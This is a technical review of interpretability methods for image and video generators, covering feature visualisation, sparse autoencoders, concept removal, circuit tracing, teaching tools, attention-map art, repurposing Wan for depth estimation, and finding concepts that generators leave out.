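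In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images got higher ratings than those of earlier methods, and participants' own descriptions of them were closer to the correct class. This shows the images are easier to recognise, but not that they help people predict what the unit will do. One of the rating tasks also gave VITAL an advantage, because participants judged how well an image matched photographs that strongly activate the unit, and VITAL uses such photographs as its target.

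The two teams' results for MACO differ a lot. Fel and colleagues found that six other networks recognised the intended class in 82 to 97% of the MACO images they made for one version of ResNet. Görgün and colleagues found that another version, ResNet-50, recognised only 29% of the MACO images made for it. The gap may come from the network version or the image resolution, which suggests that the method is sensitive to such choices.

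None of the three methods removes the limit that Geirhos and colleagues proved. MACO and Feature Accentuation still maximise an activation, although Feature Accentuation is used for the narrower question of what a unit responds to in one photograph. The theorem as stated doesn't cover VITAL, because VITAL doesn't search for a maximum. But much the same reasoning seems to apply, since two units can respond identically to all the photographs that VITAL uses and differently to others.

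### A video generator as the illustrator

*TRANSPORTER* (Stergiou, 2026) uses a video generator to explain a different kind of network, one that answers questions about a video clip in words. Such a network scores every possible next word, and *TRANSPORTER* generates videos to illustrate what a change in these scores corresponds to. Given a clip of a red bowling ball, for example, it produces versions in which the ball is blue and the rest of the scene stays nearly the same.

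The generator is Wan 2.2. For each pair of words, the software learns a vector q that it adds to the prompt's representation. If c is the prompt with "red", c′ the prompt with "blue" and v the velocity that Wan predicts, it trains q so that

v(c + Δ·q) ≈ v(c) + Δ·[v(c′) − v(c)]

Here Δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the studied model's scores differ between the two versions. The calculation uses a separate network to translate Wan's latents into the studied model's internal format.

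TRANSPORTER's videos are far clearer than those from older methods, which apply gradient ascent to whole clips. For the word "walk", the older method in the comparison produced an abstract shape, while TRANSPORTER produced a full scene. TRANSPORTER scored 35.4 for one model on an automatic measure of how well a video matches its caption, while the best older method scored 16.7.

However, the formula takes the direction of the change, v(c′) − v(c), entirely from Wan, and the model under study determines only the size of the change, Δ. When the word changes from "wipe" to "spray", a spray bottle appears in the video, which Stergiou reads as evidence of how the model under study connects objects with actions. But Wan could have added the bottle because its own training videos show spraying that way. The same uncertainty affects any feature visualisation that relies on a generative model. High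 scores for realism and for matching the caption can't resolve it, because a good generator would get them anyway.

A better test would be to show people the videos and ask them to predict the model's answers to new clips. Another would be to repeat the process with a different generator and see whether the bottle still appears.

### Units inside a video generator

One could also try to visualise a unit of the video generator itself. In a video diffusion transformer, a unit's activation depends on the noisy latent, the noise level s and the prompt p. If the software changed the noisy latent freely, the network might receive something that looks like no mixture of video and noise it has ever seen. A natural solution would be to optimise a clean latent x0 and add fresh noise x1 at every step:

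x0* = argmax { average over x1 of f((1 − s)·x0 + s·x1, s, p) − λ·R(x0) }

The result would apply to only one noise level and one prompt. The layer outputs of the small Wan 2.1 alone contain 30 × 1,536 = 46,080 units. With 50 denoising steps, there are about 2.3 million possible visualisations for a single prompt. At s = 0.97, the clean latent makes up only 3% of the input, so changing it would have little effect on the unit.

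The prompt also complicates the interpretation. Through cross-attention, a unit might respond to the word "dog" whatever the latent contains. With an empty prompt, the software would have to activate the unit some other way, and the resulting video might have nothing to do with dogs.

In video, the software can also excite a unit with rapid flicker, much as it does with fine-grained noise in a still image. Penalising differences between frames would reduce the flicker but also weaken fast motion, as the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels weakens edges. Because of self-attention, a unit at one position may also respond to something elsewhere in the clip, seconds earlier or later.

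Photographs did well in the human studies, so it would be sensible to start with real clips. Researchers could add noise to a large collection, run it through the generator, and list the clips that activate a unit most at each noise level. This would show what the unit responds to, but explaining a generated video also requires knowing how the unit affects the output. To test that, researchers could raise or lower the unit's activation during generation and compare the resulting videos. If the unit responds to several kinds of things, as the one for cats, foxes and cars does, its effect may be just as hard to describe. This is one reason to look for combinations of units that have a single meaning.

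## Can activations be split into features that people can name?

A unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars is easier to explain if the network represents each thing as a direction in activation space, which is a pattern across many units. A layer of the small Wan 2.1 model outputs 1,536 numbers per token, so at most 1,536 directions can be at right angles to one another. To represent more things than that, the network must use directions that overlap, which researchers call superposition.

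Two units can hold three overlapping directions, for example (1, 0) for "dog", (−0.5, 0.87) for "car" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "water". The first unit has the same value for a car as for water, so a picture of what drives it would be confusing. We can still read each direction by taking the dot product of the activations with it and setting negative results to zero. A dog of strength 2 then scores 2 for "dog" and 0 for the others. But if a car of strength 1 is also there, the activations are (1.5, 0.87) and the scores are 1.5 for "dog" and 0 for "car", so overlapping directions can be read correctly only if few things occur in the same place at once.

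### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions in recorded activations, without labels. It has nothing to do with the autoencoder that compresses the video. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, used this form on the image generator PixArt, with a for the activations of one token:

l = ReLU(W_enc·a + b_enc)

z = TopK(l)

â = W_dec·z

The encoder (the first two lines) computes a score for every feature, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the remaining features, each weighted by its score. Each feature's direction is a column of W_dec, and together these columns form the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖a − â‖². Some versions replace TopK with a penalty λ·Σ|z| added to the error. Dictionaries are large, and the biggest in *TIDE* has 73,728 features.

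This training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, whether or not anyone can name them. To name a feature, researchers look at the patches that activate it most and describe what they have in common. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this process for image generators. For each feature, it takes the patch from each image that activates the feature most, then keeps the top 64. SigLIP 2, a network that matches images to text, turns each patch into a list of numbers. The average of these lists, weighted by activation, represents the feature. A user can then type "red dress" and get the feature whose average best matches the words.

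A name found this way depends on the feature's strongest activations, so the limits that Geirhos and colleagues proved for units are a reason for caution here too. Even if the 64 patches that activate a feature most strongly all show red dresses, the feature may respond to something else at a tenth of that strength.

### Features that last from frame to frame

A feature for "hand" should stay active while the hand is visible in a video. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) tested this in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, using two encoders rather than video generators. The encoders were DINOv2, which processes each frame separately, and VideoMAE, which learned from video. The sparse autoencoders converted each token's 768 numbers into 6,144 features, with 64 active at a time.

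They measured stability by correlating a feature's activations in one frame with those in the next. The correlation averaged 0.435 for DINOv2's original activations and 0.277 for the features, a drop of 36%. They attribute the drop to TopK, which keeps the 64 highest-scoring features and sets the rest to zero. If the features ranked 64th and 65th score 0.51 and 0.50, a tiny change in the picture can swap them, and the one that had been kept drops to zero.

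The remedy is an extra term in the training loss:

−log [ exp(sim(z_t,p, z_t+1,p)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(z_t,p, z_t+1,j)/τ) ]

Here z_t,p is the list of feature activations at position p in frame t, sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant. The term is small when the features at a position resemble those at the same position in the next frame more than they resemble those of other patches. Some versions also train a fifth of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations alone ("grouping" in the table). The last column gives a linear probe's accuracy at classifying the action in the clip.

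| DINOv2 | Variance reconstructed | Correlation between frames | Actions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| The same, smoothed over frames | – | 0.280 | 7.1% |
| With the extra term | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| With the term and grouping | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for stability | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

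The most stable dictionary reconstructs only 28% of the variance, and the rest could matter. The accuracy column is also weak evidence that the learned directions mean anything, because they scored 19.7% and random, untrained directions used as a control scored 19.6%.

The extra term compares the same position in both frames, so it suits a fixed camera and objects that barely move. On a collection with more camera movement, accuracy was 33.3% with the original activations, 28.3% with ordinary features and 30.5% with the extra term.

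The study also found a flaw in a common score for whether a feature has a single meaning. The score measures the similarity between clips that activate a feature, but it depends on which model is used to measure that similarity. When similarity was measured using the encoder that produced the features, VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.35. When it was measured using CLIP for both, the scores were all about 0.68.

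### Features that last through denoising

A diffusion model's activations also depend on the noise level, so the autoencoder in *TIDE* first uses that level to rescale and shift them. This lowered the reconstruction error on new images from 0.0123 to 0.0102. But each denoising step still gets its own list of active features, so the dictionary doesn't directly show when something entered the image.

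Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, trained on whole sequences of activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5, sampled at six points during denoising. Much of each activation can be predicted from the one before, so they fit a linear predictor and keep only the remainder:

r_i = a_i − (W_i·a_(i−1) + b_i)

Suppose one number in the activations takes the values 0, 0, 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the predictor multiplies the previous value by 0.9. Subtracting the predictions leaves remainders of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, which mark the moment of change. An autoencoder trained on remainders can use one feature for that moment, without using capacity on what the network carries forward.

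With this method, 64% of the features made at least three fifths of their change at a single transition between sampled points, compared with 4% for an autoencoder trained on the raw sequences. This measure favours the new method because both use the same linear predictor. When change is measured by simple differences between neighbouring points, the figures are 59% and 37%.

In a better test, the researchers controlled when the change happened by switching the prompt partway through denoising, for instance from a cat to a tiger, at one of four steps. Using the five features that changed most, they identified the right step in 60% of 1,160 runs. With the autoencoder trained on raw sequences, the figure was 25%, the same as guessing. When the second prompt was there from the start, the method correctly placed the change at the first transition in 260 of 290 runs.

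Similar features in a video model could help determine when it chooses a route, which the clean estimate shows only once the choice is visible. However, five features couldn't identify the kind of edit, and the researchers don't settle what causal role the features play. They studied one layer in Stable Diffusion and one in another image generator. Features for video would also have to remain stable across frames.

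### Removing a concept from generated videos

In *EraseSAE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to two text-to-video models, CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo, to stop them generating nudity or particular celebrities. They say this is the first use of sparse autoencoders to remove concepts from text-to-video models, and that nobody had previously studied sparse autoencoders in such models. Yeung and colleagues and *D-Scope* mention image generators but no video generators in their overviews of earlier work. This fits the claim but doesn't establish it, since both papers are about images.

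The autoencoder processes one layer's activations with two-dimensional convolutions, so it takes neighbouring patches into account. It has one branch for the scene and another for the concepts to be removed, where each concept has its own group of features. During training, the model's cross-attention maps for the concept's name mark where the concept is. The scene branch must reconstruct everything outside that region, and a penalty discourages concept features from firing in the wrong place or for the wrong concept. Another loss term keeps the scene features steady between frames.

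These features therefore get their names before training, and they share the problems of the attention maps they depend on. The features for five celebrities had an average purity of 0.76 (76% of their activation came from clips of the right person), compared with 0.37 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The training penalises activation for the wrong person, so the higher purity shows that the penalty worked, but not that the video model itself keeps the five people apart.

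To choose features, the researchers compare each one's average activation for the target, μ, with its strongest average for the background or any other concept, μ₀, and compute

score = μ·max(0, log(μ/μ₀))

A feature that averages 4 on the target and 1 on its closest competitor scores 5.5, while one that averages 6 and 5 scores only 1.1 because it hardly distinguishes the two. Features that fire in too few of the target's clips are excluded.

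At each denoising step, the chosen features mark the regions where the concept is active. The software then combines the network's prediction for the original prompt, p₁, with its prediction for a safe alternative, p₂:

p₁ − s·(p₁ − p₂)·M

M is 1 in the marked regions and 0 elsewhere, and s sets the strength. On 100 test prompts, this lowered the rate at which a detector found nudity from 28.3% to 2.6% for CogVideoX and from 68.1% to 7.1% for HunyuanVideo. It also worked against prompts designed to get around such filters. On the longest of these, the rate fell from 29.3% to 4.7% for CogVideoX and from 23.6% to 5.1% for HunyuanVideo.

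The damage elsewhere was fairly small. A score for generating the requested objects fell from 79.9 to 77.8 on CogVideoX and from 83.9 to 80.6 on HunyuanVideo. Similarity to the unaltered videos was 75 out of 100 on CogVideoX and 66 on HunyuanVideo, higher than for any competing method, though part of the difference from the unaltered videos is the removed content. Removing celebrities was harder. The detector still recognised the target in 8.0% of CogVideoX's videos and 19.2% of HunyuanVideo's, and it recognised the other four people in 58.6% and 61.5%.

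For interpretability, the most important comparison is between ways of using the features. The figures are for HunyuanVideo.

| Intervention | Nudity rate | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | – |
| Ordinary negative prompt | 57.3% | 47.1 |
| Subtracting the chosen features | 51.3% | 62.3 |
| Zeroing all activations in the marked regions | 6.6% | 53.5 |
| Replacing the prompt's influence in the marked regions | 7.1% | 65.7 |

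Subtracting the features removes only a quarter of the nudity, perhaps because other features carry the same concept or later layers restore it. The features locate the concept well, but most of the removal comes from the network's response to a different prompt. The comparison lacks a mask taken directly from the cross-attention maps, which would show how much the sparse autoencoder adds.

### A clear name and a weak control

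*D-Scope* deals with this gap between recognising a concept and controlling it. After its search finds a feature for, say, "wooden table", the software adds the feature's decoder direction to the table's tokens at every denoising step, keeping the prompt and seed fixed.

According to the paper, a feature people can interpret may not control generation, but on average the chosen features changed images as intended. In 1,000 test cases on each of three image generators, the best dictionaries produced 78 to 86% of the improvement produced by a direction computed with full knowledge of the target image's activations.

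Those figures are probably optimistic. SigLIP 2 both selects the feature and scores the result, and the researchers report the strength that scored best in each case. The main results also don't include a comparison with a randomly chosen feature.

On every generator and with all 15 dictionaries, searching for the difference between "red dress" and "dress" found more effective features than searching for "red dress" alone. It reduced unwanted changes outside the target region with 14 of the 15 dictionaries on one generator, but increased them with all 15 on another. Xu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the patches show what activates a feature, which depends on the encoder, while the feature's effect on the image depends on its decoder direction and how later layers process it.

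Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features either. One of the 150 sparse autoencoders trained in the study reconstructed 99.97% of the variance with only 1.5% of its features in use.

### Tracing one feature back to others

A list of active features doesn't explain how the network got from the words to the picture. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces the connections in the image generator Flux. After attention, each transformer layer applies a small network called an MLP to every token separately. The researchers trained transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the MLP's output from its input. Transcoder features therefore describe what the MLP does instead of what is present at one point in the network.

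For a given prompt and denoising step, they hold the attention weights and certain scaling factors at the values from that run. The remaining path from one feature to a later one is then linear, and the later feature's input is a sum of contributions:

contribution = z·(g·d)

The earlier feature contributes z(g·d) to the later feature's input, where z is the earlier feature's activation, d is its decoder direction, and g is the gradient of the later feature's input with respect to the activations at that point (leaving out a scaling factor in the MLP's output). A feature with z = 3 and g·d = 0.5 contributes +1.5, and one with z = 2 and g·d = −0.4 contributes −0.8. Repeating the calculation for the most important sources gives a graph. One graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes and about 40 minutes on an H100 graphics card.

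When asked for a white stop sign, Flux tends to draw a red one. In the graph for an image feature that detects red, text features on the words "stop sign" raise its input and features for "white" lower it, but the increase is larger. The researchers tested this explanation of the model's choice on eight prompts for objects in unusual colours, with 30 seeds each. They multiplied selected features' activations by −80, and someone who did not know the condition labelled the images.

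| Features changed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| The red feature | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| The red feature and three that often fire with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| The red feature and three from its graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

For colour, the features chosen using the graph did better than features that often fire together, but the difference is not statistically significant. The graph's features destroyed fewer objects overall, although with "a blue strawberry" they destroyed the object for all 30 seeds. Multiplying by −80 puts the network far outside its normal range, so the experiment supports the claimed connections but doesn't prove that they work this way in an ordinary run.

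In these graphs, text features and inputs supply 90% of the total contributions at the first of four denoising steps and 5% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72% of images when done in the first two steps and from none when done in the last two. This fits the evidence that video models determine a clip's main content early in denoising.

Each graph explains only one feature at one layer and step, not the whole image. Earlier features account for just 46% of the input to a typical image feature, and approximation errors account for another 30%. The graphs also can't explain why the model attended where it did, because the method holds the attention weights constant. A five-second Wan clip has about 32 times as many tokens as one of these images, so the same analysis of a video would take much more compute.

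### Are the dictionaries necessary?

More than one dictionary can describe the same network. Suppose the activation (1, 0) stands for red, (0, 1) for a car and (1, 1) for a red car. One dictionary has directions for "red" and "car", and another has a third direction for "red car". The first would explain a clip of a red car by two features and the second by one. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly with at most two features, so we can't use the reconstruction error to decide which is right.

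According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same language model got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could fire on any awe-inspiring text or on unrelated text. Dokme and Vishwanath trained each of their dictionaries three times and got nearly identical scores, but similar scores don't show that the runs found the same features.

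Other researchers question whether single neurons are as confusing as advocates of dictionaries assume. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. For example, a neuron in GoogLeNet responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which looks arbitrary. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, because it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes suppress it.

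Most of the new figures come from language models. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main function and 7% have two related ones. In a random sample of 500 neurons from the older GPT-2 XL, about 70% had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the definition of a single meaning too loose and doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does.

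Arora, Wu and colleagues provide some independent support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that, in language models, descriptions based on MLP neurons are as sparse as those based on sparse autoencoder features. But according to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, MIT researchers found that the vectors for different tokens overlap in the output layers of several language models, as superposition predicts. Both results could be true, because the first concerns neurons inside the MLPs and the second concerns vectors at the model's output.

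None of these results comes from a video generator. Researchers could compare neurons and dictionary features in one by changing the same number of each during generation, then measuring how reliably the intended property of the clip changes and how much else changes. If neurons did as well, researchers could avoid both training a dictionary and the reconstruction error it introduces.

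## How are these visualisations used in teaching, art and research?

A visualisation of a model's internals can be useful even if it doesn't explain a decision. For example, a teacher can use the attention map for the word "kiss" in a generated clip to show how words in a prompt influence a video, and may leave out most of the layers to keep the lesson short. An artist can exhibit the same map even if it gives a wrong idea of how the model works. But a researcher who claims that the map determined where the kiss appears has to test this by changing the map and checking whether the kiss moves.

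### Teaching tools in the browser

Several free tools let students explore a neural network in a web browser. *GAN Lab* (Kahng, Thorat and Chau, 2018) lets students train a GAN, in which one network generates samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. Students can run the training step by step and watch the intermediate results. *CNN Explainer* (2020) covers image classifiers. In one example, students follow a picture of a coffee cup through the layers to the label "espresso", and can zoom in to see the multiplications and additions in a single convolution.

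*Diffusion Explorer* (2025) is closer to video generators. It shows points on a plane moving from random positions into a pattern. Learners can also draw a pattern by hand and train a small diffusion model on it. The same theory applies to images and video, so learners can study it with two numbers per sample instead of the two million in a video latent.

*Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) is a tool for learning how the image generator Stable Diffusion works. The learner picks one of 13 prompts, moves through the denoising steps, and changes the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the software amplifies the prompt's influence. The tool uses results computed in advance. Each prompt is paired with another that differs by a few words. Adding "pixar character" to a prompt about a bunny makes the picture more like a cartoon but keeps the bunny's pose. This small intervention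 gives the learner better evidence of what those words do than a heat map would.

Some of the tool's simplifications could mislead, however. At each step it seems to decode the latent with the noise still in it, which makes the picture appear to emerge late. Decoding the model's estimate of the clean latent would usually show the layout much earlier. The tool also draws each run as a path on a UMAP plot. UMAP doesn't preserve distances like the gap between two paths, so a learner may wrongly take that gap as a measure of how much the extra words changed the image. The team tried many UMAP settings and saw little effect on the local structure, but that isn't evidence that the larger distances are reliable.

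Lee and colleagues had 56 people with little knowledge of AI use both the tool and a popular blog post, half starting with the tool and half with the blog post. Forty-four preferred the tool. Participants also rated it higher, for instance 4.29 out of 5 for explaining the guidance scale, compared with 2.91 for the blog post. These results are opinions about learning, and the study's quiz served only to exclude people who had not used the material properly. Its questions were easy, such as which guidance values the tool offers.

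### Enjoying a lesson and learning from it

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lets learners see how the language model GPT-2 processes text. The learner types a sentence, watches it flow through the layers as coloured bands, and can click on the attention mechanism to see how its weights are calculated. The tool then lists the most likely next words. A slider sets the temperature, a number that divides the words' scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1, 0.98 and 0.02 at 0.5, and 0.73 and 0.27 at 2. The slider shows that temperature, often described as "creativity", only changes how evenly the model spreads its probability.

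For the version published in 2026, the team ran a randomised online experiment. Ninety people who knew little about generative AI each studied the tool, a blog post or a video series for up to 45 minutes, then took a closed-book quiz of seven questions. The tool's users got 73.3% of the answers right, significantly more than either other group (p = 0.021 for both comparisons). They did better than the video group on the model's overall structure, and better than the blog group on how the model chooses the next word. Their lead on attention fell just short of statistical significance. Their scores were comparatively low on the MLP, the only topic for which the tool had no interactive part.

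People who watched the videos rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored about as low as the blog readers. Learners' confidence is therefore a poor measure of what they learned from a visualisation, and the same may be true of researchers who find a picture convincing.

This is decent evidence of short-term learning, though it has weaknesses. The researchers excluded 38 of 128 participants, for reasons such as failing simple questions about their material or spending too little time on it. If the three groups lost different kinds of people, they may no longer be comparable. The participants took no quiz beforehand, and the statistical tests were one-sided, which makes it easier to reach significance. The final quiz came straight after the lesson, so we don't know what people would remember weeks later. Universities have adopted the tool in their courses,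 but we can't judge how well it works in a classroom from a study of paid online volunteers.

None of these five tools shows a video generator, and a student who applied Transformer Explainer's lessons to one would get some things wrong. GPT-2 generates text one token at a time, while Wan works on the whole clip at once. Both use the same attention formula, so a lesson on video could reuse that part, but it would also have to show how the model removes noise from a whole clip. Students could look at the model's estimate of the clean clip after five denoising steps, guess which route the elf will take through the maze, then watch the finished clip. A video model would probably be too slow to run in a browser, so the lesson would need clips generated in advance.

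### Attention maps as artworks

Commercial video generators give artists little more than a prompt box. In *Attention of a Kiss*, Cole and Grierson (2025) wanted to work with what happens inside the model, so they recorded the cross-attention maps of the small version of Wan 2.1 during generation. The model has 30 layers with 12 heads each, which gives 360 maps per word at each denoising step. They generated eight clips from four prompts and built an interface for browsing the maps of selected words, such as "cat", "car" and "kiss".

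They then made three artworks from maps like these. One, also called *Attention of a Kiss*, shows the map for "kiss" changing over the denoising steps, from a blur to two recognisable figures. Another shows the maps for the word "cinematic" from eight kissing scenes. The third places a kiss next to a collision between planets, and the two look very similar in the early steps.

Cole and Grierson also use the maps to learn about the model. The map for "cat" covered the cat, but when the cat played with a ball, the maps for "cat" and "ball" often each covered both objects. They suggest that attention reflects the relationship between the objects as well as their outlines. At step 2 of 15, a map already showed the composition while the decoded video still looked like noise, which they take as a sign that the composition is fixed very early.

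The early timing agrees with other evidence, but the comparison probably exaggerates how far ahead the map is, because it seems to use a decoding of the noisy latent rather than of the clean estimate.

Cole and Grierson also observe that identity and gender are almost invisible in the maps, which reduce the kiss to a more mythical image. This works as a reading of the artwork, but it would be a weak claim about the model, because the maps are so coarse that they would lose much of the detail in a face whatever the model represents. Cole and Grierson say their observations are meant to build intuition rather than prove anything, and the artworks don't depend on the observations being right.

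### Bending the maps

In their next project, *AttentionBender*, Cole and Grierson (2026) changed the cross-attention maps instead of only displaying them. They shifted, scaled, rotated, flipped, blurred, sharpened or amplified the maps while Wan was generating. They made 4,560 clips from five prompts with three seeds each, and compared them with unaltered clips.

When they shifted the maps for all words to the right, the main subject moved with them, though it often smeared or broke apart. Flipping the maps upside down did not produce an upside-down horse. An eye or the mane stayed recognisable, but the nose looked like a hoof. They conclude that cross-attention spreads content over the frame, and that other parts of the network probably determine what an object looks like.

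The attention formula supports this. In cross-attention, the values come from the text, so within a given attention head the value for "horse" is the same for every video token. Flipping the map changes which places receive that value, but the value doesn't indicate whether a token is at the horse's head or its hooves. The network has to determine that elsewhere, for example through self-attention.

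Changing the map for a single word often had little visible effect, even when it was the main noun. The pair suggest this is because the text encoder has already spread the word's meaning over other tokens. Changes had more effect in the first three of the ten denoising steps than in the last three, and more in layers 13 to 18 than in the early or late layers. This fits the experiments on Wan 2.2 in which swapping a middle layer at the first step switched the chosen object.

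We can learn more from these thousands of interventions than from the maps alone. But Cole and Grierson studied only one model, judged the clips by eye, and didn't compare the flips with random scrambling of the same maps. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how much of the damage comes from turning the maps upside down and how much would come from any disturbance.

*Real-Time AttentionBender* (Cole and Grierson, 2026) lets artists use sliders to change the model's self-attention, cross-attention and MLPs, down to individual neurons, while the video plays at about 15 frames per second. In one example, turning down the words "purple tulip" in the prompt "a purple tulip flower" changes the flower's colour but preserves the composition. According to the paper, the immediate response gives artists "material intimacy" with the model, meaning a feel for what particular layers and neurons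 contribute.

The evidence for this is the pair's own experience and a set of sample images. They plan to run a study with other artists and to test quantitatively what the layers do.

The tool may also give artists the wrong impression of a layer. To run fast enough, it reuses stored results from earlier frames, which can weaken the effect of a change. An artist who moves a slider and sees nothing happen may conclude that the layer doesn't matter. The interface has controls to reset or disable the store, but using them limits how long the video stays coherent. The real-time versions of Wan also generate frames in order and in only a few denoising steps, so what an artist learns from them may not apply to the ordinary model.

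Researchers could test whether artists gain such an intuition by giving them an hour with the tool, then showing them new pairs of altered clips and asking which clip in each pair came from a change to an early layer. If the artists did better than people who had spent the hour looking at labelled examples, using the tool would have taught them something about the model.

### Turning a generator into a measuring instrument

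In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, turned Wan 2.1 into GenCeption, a model that analyses videos instead of generating them. It takes a clip and a text instruction and can return a depth map, which shows how far away each point is. It can also outline an object described in words, estimate which way surfaces face, or recover the camera's path. For body poses, the team added extra tokens that the software converts into the coordinates of a person's joints.

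GenCeption needs only one pass through the network. It receives the clean latent of the clip, with the noise level set to 0, and the software reverses the sign of the predicted velocity. The team found that reversing the sign sped up training and improved the results, and the formula for the velocity, x1 − x0, suggests why. A clean input contains no information about the noise x1, so the network's best prediction of x1 is the average of the noise, which is zero. The best prediction of the velocity is then −x0, and reversing the sign gives x0, the original clip. So even before fine-tuning, the network should return something like its input, which fine-tuning has to turn into a depth map.

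For the fine-tuning, the researchers rendered 7,500 clips of digital people in motion, for which the rendering software provides the exact depth. They then measured the model's average relative error on three depth benchmarks. An error of 0.1 means the model might place a point 10 metres away at 9 or 11 metres.

| Starting network | Parameters | Clips used for depth training | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
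| V-JEPA | 0.6 billion | 7,500 | 0.281 |
| VideoMAE V2 | 1 billion | 7,500 | 0.154 |
| Wan 2.1, small | 1.3 billion | 7,500 | 0.122 |
| Wan 2.1, large | 14 billion | 7,500 | 0.093 |
| Wan 2.1, large | 14 billion | 8,080 | 0.071 |
| VGGT-Ω, a specialised model | 1 billion | about 3 million | 0.067 |

The 580 extra clips in the fifth row came from three other synthetic collections and cut the error by about a quarter. With them, GenCeption nearly matches a model trained on hundreds of times as many clips, although these counts exclude the videos originally used to train Wan. GenCeption also works on animals, even though its depth training used almost entirely people, and its output can include a cat's whiskers.

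The team concludes that learning to generate video prepares a network better for such tasks than the training used for V-JEPA or VideoMAE. The comparison supports this only weakly, because the networks also differ in size and training videos. A comparison within Wan gives clearer evidence that its training matters. The model hardly improved when it started from random weights, and it did better the more of Wan's trained layers the team kept.

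*GenSight* (2026) applies the same idea to robotics. The model both generates and analyses video, and it outlines the acting body in a clip, such as a robot arm, more accurately than GenCeption.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues call their results strong evidence for a universal "world model" inside video generators. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind argues video generators already contain the world models computer vision has been missing* notes that this is contested. One recent definition of world models excludes text-to-video models because they get no feedback from the real world, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers generative video models a dead end. The depth scores can't settle the dispute, because estimating depth in a finished clip requires knowledge of how scenes look in space, while a world model should also predict what happens next.

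### Useful without an explanation

GenCeption's accuracy shows that Wan's weights are a good starting point for estimating depth, but not how Wan represents depth or whether it uses depth when generating a clip.

Suppose two units in a network have activations 3 and 1, and the depth is their sum, 4. A second network holds the same information rotated by 45 degrees, so its units have activations (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83 and (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41. The depth is now √2 times the first activation, which is again 4. Both networks would get the same benchmark score, but only the second has a single unit that represents depth. The score depends on whether the fine-tuned network can access the information, and many internal arrangements allow that.

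Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so GenCeption may compute depth in a way that Wan does not. And GenCeption runs on an existing video at a noise level of 0, whereas when Wan generates a clip, what happens in it is largely determined while the latent is still mostly noise. Even a complete account of how GenCeption estimates depth would therefore leave out the steps that largely determine which video Wan generates.

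Researchers can measure how well much of the practical work on video models performs without knowing why the model made the original video. They screen runs by their early estimates of the clean video, discard implausible candidates with probes, edit clips by copying attention maps, and remove unwanted content with sparse autoencoders.

### Finding what a generator leaves out

Visualisation can also reveal a model's failures without opening the model at all. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for things that image generators fail to draw. They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a collection on which all four generators in the study had trained, and had each generator make a new picture from every caption. They then ran the real and generated pictures through the image encoder DINOv2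 and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 32,000 features, which they call concepts. For each concept k, they compared the average activations:

δ(k) = σ(average in generated pictures − average in real pictures)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so δ is 0.5 if the averages are equal. If a concept averages 3 in the real pictures and 0.5 in the generated ones, δ is σ(−2.5) ≈ 0.08. The researchers call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

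The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white areas of documents, while palm trees and wooden backgrounds were exaggerated. In one example, Kandinsky was the only generator to leave out a pan mentioned in the caption. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar strengths and gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 between their δ values, compared with only 0.41 between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt. Rare concepts tended to show the largest differences, which suggests that the generators were trained on too few examples of them.

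On the project's website, users can browse the concepts on a UMAP plot coloured by δ and open the pictures behind each point, which makes it easy to find suspicious gaps that nobody thought to look for. However, the method can only find concepts that DINOv2 and the sparse autoencoder capture, and 10,000 pictures may be too few for the rarest ones. With an encoder that captures motion, researchers could use the same method to look for movements that video generators leave out.

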